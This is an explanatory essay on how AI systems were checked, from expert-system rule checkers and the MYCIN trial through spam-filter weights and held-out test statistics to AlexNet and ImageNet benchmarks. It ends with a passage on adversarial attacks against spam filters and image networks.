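# From hand-written rules to deep neural networks: how the shift of the 2010s changed the evaluation and safety of AI systems

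## How rule-based and statistical systems were checked before 2012

Until about 2012, most leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems used rules or measurements that people had designed. Over the next decade, deep neural networks, models made of many layers of simple numerical units, displaced them in image recognition, game playing and language. These networks learn from data both what to measure and how to decide. Engineers had developed several ways of checking the older systems before trusting them, and the shift raised the question of which checks still worked and what could replace the others.

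To check a system, engineers need a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof, inspection or test. Two kinds of AI system were in wide use before 2012. A rule-based system makes decisions using explicit if-then rules that people have written. A statistical system learns numerical weights from examples, but people choose the features to which those weights apply. A feature is a measurable property of the input, such as how often a word occurs in a message.

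### The ONCOCIN rule checker

The best-known rule-based systems were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of rules, called a knowledge base. Researchers at Stanford University built two for medicine. MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections. ONCOCIN advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment protocols, the written plans that specify which drugs a patient receives, at what dose and when. ONCOCIN's rule 75, for example, applies to the drugs in two chemotherapy combinations: if the patient is starting the first cycle after an aborted one, and blood counts do not call for a lower dose, then the dose is 75 percent of the previous dose. An oncologist with no programming experience can read that rule and object to it.

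Errors creep in between the oncologist's head and the computer. The expert may leave something out, the engineer who encodes the rules may misunderstand the medicine, and either may mistype. In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that searches ONCOCIN's rules for four kinds of defect:

- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
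- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one of them carries extra conditions, so that whenever the stricter rule applies the looser one applies too.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies one.

The checker sorts the rules into sets that each determine one quantity in one context. For each set, it collects every condition used in the rules, builds a table of all possible combinations of those conditions, and enters the rules' conclusions for each combination. Suwa and colleagues illustrated the procedure with seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan in the chemotherapy combination CVP. In their example, an engineer had added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had caused any errors. The rules depend on three conditions with two values each,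 so the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

| Case | Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | 80 (76 in reserve) | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67, same dose | Redundancy |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 76 | None |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
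| 5 | No | No | Yes | 82 (76 in reserve) | None |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 600 and 69, different doses | Conflict |
| 7 | No | No | No | 76 | None |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 is a default, which the program tries only after the ordinary rules have failed, so it does not conflict with rules 80 and 82. The rules in case 6 do conflict. Rule 600 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre or the previous dose, whichever is smaller, while rule 69 also reduces the dose based on the patient's blood counts. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would have depended on which rule it tried first. For case 4, the checker printed the missing rule in English, with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for an oncologist.

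All of these faults are in the half of the table where the blood counts call for less of the drug, so testing these seven rules on any number of patients with healthy counts would not have revealed them. Checking the table also requires no patients, and engineers could do it before the rest of the program worked.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the work by Suwa and colleagues, describes repeated runs of the checker while ONCOCIN's knowledge base was growing. The checker found rules that the oncology expert had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. It once proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. While discussing why, the team realised that several separate yes/no conditions were really different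 values of a single condition. Both engineers and oncologists found the tables easier to read than the individual rules.

### The blinded trial of MYCIN

A consistent set of rules can still give bad advice, so MYCIN's developers needed a standard for judging the program's advice. In their chapter *The Problem of Evaluation*, they explain that they could not use patients' outcomes because patients on the best available treatment sometimes die, and some recover on the wrong drug. They used specialists' judgement instead. In two early studies of 15 cases each, specialists approved about 75 percent of the program's advice. That seemed low to the developers, who had hoped for majority approval in at least 90 percent of cases before any clinical use. But the specialists knew that they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were about whether a computer belonged in the clinic at all.

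In the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues had a physician unconnected with MYCIN's methods choose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. With the treatment the hospital had actually given, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis rated every prescription, in random order and uniform format, without knowing that a program had written any of them.

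The evaluators rated 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, averaging 55.5 percent, while the hospital's actual treatment scored 57.5 percent and the student 30 percent. MYCIN covered every treatable infection. So did the treating doctors, but they did it by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The other human prescribers failed to cover a treatable infection seven times in total, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis.

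This was a strong result for its time, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Out of 80 ratings each, MYCIN received 52 favourable ones and the best faculty member received 50. The evaluators also often disagreed with one another. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, while the other four would have added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's prescription. A later analysis of the same data, which the developers included in *The Problem of Evaluation*, found that two evaluators picked at random would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable about 40% of the time. In 37 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator contradicted himself, for instance by accepting a treatment from one prescriber and rejecting the same treatment from another.

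The developers also learned that fixing one fault could create another, because a new rule might interact with old rules in unforeseen ways. They therefore kept a library of past cases and reran all of them after each change, which software engineers call regression testing.

### Where checking rules fell short

Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. Their checker did not settle the matter on its own either. Of the defects it looks for among existing rules, only conflict is always a true error. A redundant rule does no harm in ONCOCIN until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. In MYCIN, which attached a numerical degree of certainty to its conclusions, a redundant rule could count the same evidence twice, but an expert might also have written a stricter rule on purpose to add a little weight. To find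 missing rules, the checker lists all combinations of conditions, including pregnant men and alcoholic infants, so someone who knows medicine has to review the list.

Later programs looked for more kinds of error. Lockheed's CHECK, the subject of *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules. It worked largely by comparing rules two at a time, and the computer scientist John Rushby gave an example of a contradiction that such comparisons miss. Suppose that P or Q implies A, that Q or R implies B, that A implies D, and that B implies not-D. When Q is true, the rules imply both D and not-D, but a checker must follow the whole chain of rules to find the contradiction.

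KB-Reducer, a tool from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, followed chains of rules to work out every combination of inputs that could lead to each conclusion. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of the field in North America, reports that this took ten hours of processor time for a knowledge base of 570 rules. Each input may be true, false or absent, so in the worst case n inputs give 3ⁿ combinations, which is about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Real knowledge bases stayed well below that, and Boeing used a later version of KB-Reducer to find faults in systems it was already running. Preece also reported that in trials of another tool, COVER, the simplest checks caught the largest share of the faults.

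These tools can check only the rules, a limitation that Preece considered fundamental and that no amount of computing removes. If a drug interacts badly with a condition that none of the rules mentions, the table has no column for that condition, and so no empty row to reveal the gap. The program itself can't take the condition into account either. Critics called expert systems brittle because they could perform like a specialist on cases their rules covered and fail without warning on cases just outside them.

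A test can easily miss a program's faults, as happened with R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX computers. According to *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, experts reviewed R1's work on 50 orders, in five rounds of ten, and the company judged it ready for routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 percent of them. The test orders had been the latest to arrive, and many were trivial. R1's developer later conceded that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders it might receive.

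Rushby's report is the fullest account of the assurance problem for AI in this period, and much of it explains why AI software was hard to trust. Small changes in a program's input could produce wildly different outputs, so good behaviour on test cases was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Expert evaluation was so expensive that developers used very few cases (he singled out the "mere 10" of the MYCIN trial). Such tests could show that a system was capable of working well, but little about how often it worked badly. The most serious problem was that most AI software had no specification, so users might not recognise a failure. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, supports his account with a survey, reported some years later, of expert-system projects at NASA, other agencies and companies. Fewer than half of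 the projects had any documented requirements, and over 60 percent had trouble judging how much of the system their tests covered.

Rushby proposed splitting a system's specification into desired competency, meaning how well it should perform, and minimum competency, meaning how badly it is allowed to perform. The desired competency may be impossible to specify except as "about as well as an expert", but the minimum may be quite easy to write down. His example was AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could define the best loading plan, but a specification could easily require that the aircraft stay balanced while its cargo moved about and dropped out by parachute, and a second program could check each plan for that.

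Such a minimum can sometimes be proved for rules. Rushby's demonstration used a toy system that packs groceries. A bag breaks at 30 pounds and counts as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. Testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs. The proof takes only a few lines, because it starts from an empty bag and only has to show that no single rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. The rule for large items adds one to a bag that holds at most five, so the bag weighs at most 24 pounds afterward. The rule for medium items adds one to at most eleven, which gives the same limit. The rule for small items fails this check and needs fixing, because a bag with fourteen two-pound items weighs 28 pounds and is not yet full, so the rule permits a fifteenth, which breaks the bag.

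Proofs of this kind remained rare. Preece found that most attempts up to the early 1990s concerned toy problems, including tic-tac-toe and this same grocery packer, and that even these took great effort. Rushby doubted that tidying up rules was the right goal. He cited two programs for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power system. Engineers had written the first program's 110 rules by hand; a checker found seven problems in them, and the program diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second program had 75 rules, which its developers had generated mechanically from a model of how the power system works. The checker raised no warnings, and the program diagnosed all 14 failures. Rushby recommended that engineers stop using rule sets without such a causal model in critical applications.

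### Hand-chosen features and learned weights

Rushby also pointed to a much simpler alternative to expert systems. Psychologists had found that for many judgements a weighted sum of a few measurements does as well as the expert. In one study of students at the University of Oregon, expert judges' predictions of grade averages had a correlation of 0.37 with the real averages, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that weighted every measurement equally reached 0.60, and one with weights fitted to past results reached 0.69. On 453 hail forecasting cases, an expert system scored 0.38 and a fitted formula scored 0.36, at what Rushby called a tiny fraction of the cost.

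Fitting weights to past results is what a statistical system does, and a spam filter is a convenient example. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) is a set of 4,601 emails that Mark Hopkins and three colleagues labelled as spam or not. They described each email by 57 features: the percentage of its words that match each of 48 chosen words or numbers, the percentage of its characters that match each of six chosen characters, and three measures of how long its runs of capital letters are. A linear classifier gives each feature x a weight w and adds up the products:

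score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₇x₅₇

If the score is above zero, the filter classifies the message as spam. The weights and the constant b are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them step by step so that the scores agree better with the labels.

Suppose training gives a weight of +1.5 to the word "remove", −4 to "george" and −1 to the constant b. A message of 100 words that contains "remove" twice, and none of the other chosen features, scores −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2, and the filter blocks it. Replacing one neutral word with "george" lowers the score to −2, so the message goes through. These weights are invented, but "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail in Spambase. The legitimate messages came from the collectors' own work and personal correspondence, and one of the dataset's four creators is George Forman.

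Because the features are few and people chose them, an engineer can read the list of weights and question why "george" is on it. The engineer can also calculate how the filter will treat messages that nobody has sent. If a sender raises the share of one word by one percentage point and changes nothing else, the score changes by exactly that word's weight. Spammers could make the same calculation, and some padded their messages with innocent words, but defenders could at least see which words would work.

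Weights can still be misread. When two words usually appear together, training may give all the weight to one or split it between them, with little effect on accuracy, so a small weight does not prove that a word is irrelevant. A pattern like "george" also predicts the right answer in the training mail but not in general. Researchers later called such patterns shortcuts, but they were a familiar hazard of statistical systems well before 2012.

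Reading the weights was never practical for larger systems. Statistical translation programs of the 2000s stored probabilities for millions of phrase pairs, and speech recognisers combined models of sounds, pronunciation and word order, each with many fitted numbers. Engineers could look up any single entry but could not judge a whole system that way. Researchers in these fields instead relied on benchmarks, which are shared test sets with an agreed scoring rule, to compare systems.

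Speech recognition has one of the oldest benchmark datasets, TIMIT, according to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021). Collected in the 1980s, it contains recordings of 630 speakers of American English, each reading ten sentences. The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Translation has no single right answer to count errors against, so in 2002 researchers at IBM proposed BLEU, a score that measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with human translations. Both scores are crude. For example, the word error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the", although leaving out "not" may reverse the meaning of the sentence.

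### What a held-out test set proves

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method behind these checks to one trick: split the data in two, let developers do whatever they like with the training part, and rank the results on the other part, the held-out test set. A system that had memorised its training examples would look perfect on them, but the held-out examples show how well it does on cases it has not seen. It is possible to calculate exactly how far to trust the result.

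A system has a true error rate, e, over everything the data source could produce, and a measured error rate, ê, on n test items. Each item is scored 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so ê is the average of the n scores. If the items are independent draws from the source, each score has an expected value of e. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how likely such an average is to differ from its expected value by more than a given amount.

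The argument starts from Markov's inequality: the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its expected value divided by that level. Apply this to the quantity exp(sn(ê − e)), where s is any positive number. It reaches exp(snt) exactly when ê exceeds e by t or more. Since the items are independent, the expected value of this quantity is a product of n factors, one for each item, and Hoeffding showed that for scores between 0 and 1 each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt). The best choice of s, the one that makes this smallest, is 4t, and it gives exp(−2nt²). An error in the other direction is no more likely than that, so the two together give

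P(|ê − e| > t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test items t is 0.0136, so the measured error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. With 1,000 items the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. Developers typically reported errors of about 7 percent on Spambase. If one of them had held out 1,500 of the emails, the margin would have been 3.5 points, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 3.5 to 10.5 percent. With ten items the margin is 43 points. A majority of the evaluators approved MYCIN's treatment in seven cases out of ten. Those cases were not random, but even if they had been, the bound would show only that the true approval rate was above 27 percent.

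The conditions of the derivation concern only the data, not what is inside the system, so it holds for a set of rules, a linear classifier or a device that nobody understands. This generality is the method's great strength.

The test items must be fresh. Researchers explained on a Google blog about machine learning competitions that once a team changes its model because of a test score, the model depends on the test set and the scores are no longer independent draws. The score can then keep improving while the true error does not. Reuse by itself is less of a problem than this feedback. If 1,000 teams finalize their systems before testing them on the same 10,000 items, multiplying the bound by 1,000 widens the margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 points, and the wider margin covers all the systems at once.

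The test items must also come from the same source as the data the system will process in use. The weight on "george" improves a filter's score on held-out Spambase mail because that mail came from the same mailboxes as the training mail. If the filter is installed at another company, the bound no longer applies, however many items the test contained. This difference between test data and data in use is called distribution shift. Hopkins and his colleagues recognized the problem and advised anyone who wanted a general-purpose filter to remove such words or gather legitimate mail from a much wider range of people.

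Even when both conditions hold, the figure is an average over typical inputs, so it does not show which inputs go wrong or how bad the worst errors are. Spambase's creators cared far more about losing a legitimate message than about letting spam through, but the error rate counts both mistakes equally. When they required that the filter block no legitimate mail in their data, 20 to 25 percent of the spam got past it. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by sampling. A system that makes no mistakes on 10,000 items could still, at 95 percent confidence, fail as often as about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is tolerable for a spam filter but would be alarming in a flight control system.

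The difference between rules and weights is clearest when a system makes a mistake. If ONCOCIN recommended a bad dose, a physician could find the rule responsible, an engineer could rewrite it, and the checker could go over every case the new rule affected. When a linear spam filter blocks a customer's email, the engineer can list how much each word contributed to the score but can't correct a single faulty line, because training set all the weights together and each depends on the others. Instead, the engineer drops a feature or collects better data, retrains the filter, and measures its error on mail not used in training. In both systems, the engineer can still read the inputs in terms that people chose, such as a blood count, a cycle of radiation or the number of times a message contains the word "remove".

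## Image recognition from 2012: networks that learn their own features

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and a computer stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255 for the brightness of its red, green and blue. No single pixel reveals whether the picture contains a cat, so programs had to compute more informative features from the pixels. Until 2012, the leading image recognition programs were statistical systems that did this in two steps. A procedure that researchers had designed turned the pixels into features, and a shallow classifier, often a weighted sum like the spam filter's, turned the features into a label.

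### Features designed by hand

The best-known image features were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients). Both summarise which way the edges run in each small block of an image. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* set out how HOG works:

- At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, both across and down. The two differences give the strength and direction of any edge there.
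- It divides the image into small cells and sorts the edges in each cell into nine bins by direction, with stronger edges counting for more.
- It groups neighbouring cells into blocks and rescales the numbers in each block, so that a faint picture and a sharp one give similar results.
- A classifier combines these numbers to judge whether part of a person is present.

An engineer can prove things about features like these. If a scene gets brighter so that every pixel value rises by c, the difference between two pixels stays the same, because (x + c) − (y + c) = x − y. If every value doubles instead, all the edge strengths double too, and the rescaling cancels the change. As long as no pixel value would exceed the maximum of 255, the detector therefore gives the same answer after either change, for every possible image.

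Researchers could also test the stages separately. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) divided a detector into four components: finding features, finding body parts, scoring how the parts fit together, and using context to settle the final detections. They had people do the work of individual components while the machine did the rest. They concluded that finding body parts was the weakest link on difficult images, so engineers knew where to direct their effort.

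The strongest systems were already hard to interpret, however. One leading detector described each region of an image with about 360,000 numbers. An engineer could explain how the program calculated any of them but could hardly review the weights given to all 360,000. Accuracy was also improving slowly, according to Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. From 2010 to 2012, gains on the standard test of object detection were small and came mostly from combining existing methods.

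### How a deep network computes a label

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with no hand-designed features. The network, later called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, takes as input the pixels of a 224 by 224 image, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

The network passes these numbers through eight layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

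output = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The part inside the brackets is the spam filter's formula. The max makes extra layers useful. Without it, each layer would only compute weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so eight layers could do no more than one.

The first five layers are convolutional, which means that each unit takes its inputs from a small patch and units at different positions share the same weights. In the first layer, a patch is 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. The layer has 96 sets of 363 weights, 34,848 in all, and applies each set to patches all over the image, so a set that responds to a vertical edge can detect one anywhere. After some of the convolutional layers, the network keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter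 less.

In the last three layers, every unit takes inputs from all the units in the layer before. Most of AlexNet's 60 million parameters are here. The final layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category, and the network converts them into probabilities. If the scores are z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, the probability of category i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

People still made important choices and left the rest to training. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that recognising objects was so complex that the task "cannot be specified even by a dataset as large as ImageNet", the collection of photographs they used. They therefore used convolutional layers, which build in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that the same patterns can occur anywhere in a picture.

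### How training sets the weights

Training starts from small random weights and uses a measure of error called the loss. For one image, AlexNet's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

A made-up example with three categories shows how the loss guides training. Suppose a picture of a dog produces scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. Calculus shows that the rate at which the loss changes with each score equals that category's probability, minus 1 if the category is correct. The rates are 0.665 for cat, −0.755 for dog and 0.090 for car, so training should raise the dog score and lower the other two.

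If a weight connects a unit with an output of 2 to the dog score, increasing the weight by a small amount raises the score by twice that amount, so the loss changes at a rate of 2 × −0.755 = −1.51. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, this weight goes up by 0.0151.

For weights further back, the calculation includes every path to the output. A unit in an earlier layer affects all three scores, so its rate is the sum of the three rates above, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If the unit's weighted sum was negative, its output is zero, and a small change to its weights has no effect. This method, called backpropagation, works backward through the layers and gives the rate for every weight in a single pass.

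AlexNet's actual rule averages the rate over 128 images at a time. With g for that average, ε for the step size and v for the change to a weight w, each update is

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg, then w ← w + v

The first term carries over most of the previous change, which smooths the path, and the second slightly shrinks the weight. The step size started at 0.01, and the researchers cut it by a factor of ten whenever progress stopped. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, or roughly 840,000 updates, and took five to six days on two graphics cards.

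With 50 parameters for every training image, the network could easily memorise its examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues tried to prevent this in two main ways. They trained it on altered copies of the images, using random crops and mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph, and changes in colour. They also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers during each step so that no unit could depend on particular others.

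Most of these methods were old. Researchers had popularised backpropagation in 1986, and in the 1990s banks read cheques with a convolutional network by Yann LeCun that learned its own features. At one point it handled more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But LeCun's 1998 network had only 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Larger networks became practical only with faster graphics cards and more labelled photographs.

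### The ImageNet results

The photographs came from ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students built by paying online workers to check images from the web. From 2010 to 2017 an annual competition used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories as a benchmark. Each test photograph has one official label, but many show several objects, so the organisers allowed five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of test images whose official label is not among the five that a system ranks as most probable.

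In 2012 AlexNet's team won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers that used hand-designed features. The winning figure slightly overstates the method's performance because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet photographs. A single network still achieved 18.2 percent. With one guess per image instead of five, the seven networks together were wrong more than a third of the time.

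The 11-point gap was too large to be due to chance. The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, and Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of 0.43 points for a test of that size. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports confidence intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the test images, and the two teams' intervals were far apart even at 99.9 percent confidence.

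The table covers the winners that used only the competition's own training images. The later figures come from the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

| Year | Winning top-5 error (percent) | Winner's features |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | Designed by hand |
| 2011 | 25.8 | Designed by hand |
| 2012 | 16.4 | Learned |
| 2013 | 11.7 | Learned |
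| 2014 | 6.7 | Learned |
| 2015 | 3.6 | Learned |
| 2016 | 3.0 | Learned |
| 2017 | 2.3 | Learned |

The categories changed in the first two years, but the task stayed the same from 2012, and the error fell by a factor of seven in five years.

### Where the "human" figure came from

The human error rate of about 5 percent, which networks are often said to have beaten in 2015, came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. After practising on 500 images, the person labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, with five guesses per image, and got 5.1 percent wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, got 6.8 percent of the same images wrong. A second person, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0 percent of 258 images wrong.

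The test measured knowledge of an unusual list of categories as well as eyesight. The list includes more than 100 breeds of dog, and in 37 percent of their errors the first person confused similar kinds of animal or object. Another 24 percent occurred because the person did not realise that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13 percent involved photographs with colour filters. Small or thin objects caused none of the person's errors. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore fail on quite different pictures, which matters if one is to replace the other.

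Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They pointed out that a system allowed five guesses can be marked correct without telling similar classes apart. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a system that recognises only "turtle" can name all five and always be right. They allowed one guess instead and accepted any label that was true of the picture, since 18 percent of the images they reviewed had more than one correct label. Five people trained for about two months and then labelled 2,000 images.

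All five were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. The best person scored 97.3 percent on the original ImageNet images and the best network of 2020 scored 95.5, close enough that chance could account for the difference. All five people were also authors of the study, and three had reviewed the test images earlier, but the best score came from someone who had not. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the people's scores stayed within a point while the networks lost 5 to 8 points. (*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes the larger drop under ordinary scoring to pictures with several valid labels.)

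Average accuracy over 1,000 categories also hides poor results in some of them. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved in each category. It was 100 percent for 121 categories, including the red fox, but as low as 59 percent for the hardest, which included hooks and water bottles.

### What convinced the sceptics

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of many who had doubted that neural networks could compete with hand-designed features. Malik recalled in Communications of the ACM that he had told Hinton the field would need to see results on the real-world datasets it already used. AlexNet provided such a result. When Krizhevsky presented it at a workshop in October 2012, everyone was impressed, but attendees disagreed about how far the result would generalise.

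Some researchers wondered whether AlexNet's 2012 result was fragile and whether other groups could repeat it. Several did in the 2013 competition, where most entries used deep convolutional networks and nine teams beat the 16.4 percent error rate that AlexNet had achieved without extra data. Other teams did considerably worse with similar networks, so training them still took skill.

It was also unclear whether success at labelling whole photographs would carry over to object detection, where a program must find each object and draw a box around it. Malik, working with Girshick and colleagues, helped settle this with a detection system called R-CNN. The system proposes about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, stretches each to a fixed size, and feeds it to a network much like AlexNet. It then passes 4,096 numbers from one of the network's last layers to a separate linear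 classifier for each kind of object.

The usual detection dataset, PASCAL VOC, had too few labelled pictures to train such a large network. Girshick and colleagues therefore trained it on ImageNet first and then on the detection data. The second step added 8 points to its mean average precision, the usual score, which falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports objects that are not there. R-CNN scored 53.7 percent, against 33.4 for a highly tuned detector based on HOG. An older system that proposed regions in the same way, but described them with hand-designed features, scored 35.1. The comparison with this older system shows that most of the gain came from the learned features.

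Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, so in theory it could stop at weights that are better than all their neighbours but still poor. About five years later, Malik wrote that there was still no convincing proof that it would find good weights. Researchers had repeatedly found that it worked and left the explanation to theorists.

### What engineers could no longer check

A trained network's cat score depends on millions of weights at once, and no line of code or single weight defines a cat. The first layer is readable, since its weights form small pictures of edges and patches of colour, but a weight in the fifth layer multiplies the output of a unit that nobody named or designed. R-CNN shows the change clearly because its last stage is an old-fashioned linear classifier. An engineer can print its 4,096 weights for "cat", just as for a spam filter, but each weight applies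 to a numbered feature, such as "feature 2,071", instead of a word like "george". Working out what such features respond to became a research field of its own.

A table of cases like ONCOCIN's was impossible. With 150,528 inputs and 256 possible values for each, there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible images, or roughly 10 to the power 362,500. Almost all of them are meaningless noise, but excluding the noise would require a definition of a meaningful picture, which nobody has.

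The number of possible pictures was just as astronomical for HOG detectors, but their designers could prove some facts about all of those pictures, such as the one about brightness. AlexNet's tolerance of changes in lighting came partly from the altered colours in its training images. The alterations cut its single-guess error by more than one percentage point, but that is an average over many images. An engineer can test how often a change in lighting changes AlexNet's label, but can't deduce from the design that it never will.

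Testing the stages separately also became harder. Parikh and Zitnick could ask a person to find body parts because people understood that stage's task. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing one of AlexNet's middle layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points, but they couldn't ask a person to do that layer's task because they had no description of it. They also couldn't repair a faulty layer by rewriting it, so they had to train the network again, as with the spam filter.

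The held-out test set survived the change intact and became the main evidence that a network worked, with all its old limits.

Image recognition was not safe before networks learned their own features. Like the networks, the older programs had no definition of a cat, only a definition of an edge. None of the best older program's five guesses matched the official label on about a quarter of the test images. For most purposes, a readable program that fails that often is worse than an unreadable one that fails on 2 percent.

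Still, ease of checking played no part in the choice, because the competition ranked its image classifiers by error alone. Within months of the 2012 result, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed. By 2014, all of the competition's top entrants used convolutional networks. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, recalls spending 12 years on an earlier textbook that was partly obsolete when it appeared in 2018, because deep learning had displaced nearly all the older methods.

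## Images altered to fool a network, from 2013

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters long before anyone fooled a deep network. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured how well this works in *Adversarial Classification*. They trained a filter on messages from a linguistics mailing list and let a simulated spammer, who knew all the filter's weights, add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages without the added words and all 481 with them.

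Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that worked out which words such a spammer would add and allowed for them. It missed only 93 spam messages, but its designers knew the spammer's method and budget exactly. When the two sides took turns adapting, they never settled on fixed strategies. Once spammers overused a word, the retrained filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped it, and after the next retraining the filter treated it as a sign of legitimate mail again.

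Spammers usually can't see a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested what an outsider could do against two filters trained on nearly half a million Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers already used them. Words that were common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer was enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

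If the attacker could send test messages, 30 words were enough. The attacker changes a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, so the message is right at the filter's boundary. The attacker then adds a single word to that message. If the filter lets it through, the word has a favourable weight. The filter that caught more ordinary spam also had more words with extreme weights, so a better score on ordinary mail did not mean better resistance to attack.

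### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and several colleagues used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to a photograph's pixels that would make an image network give the wrong label. The search reliably found one, and for ImageNet photographs the change was too small for people to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

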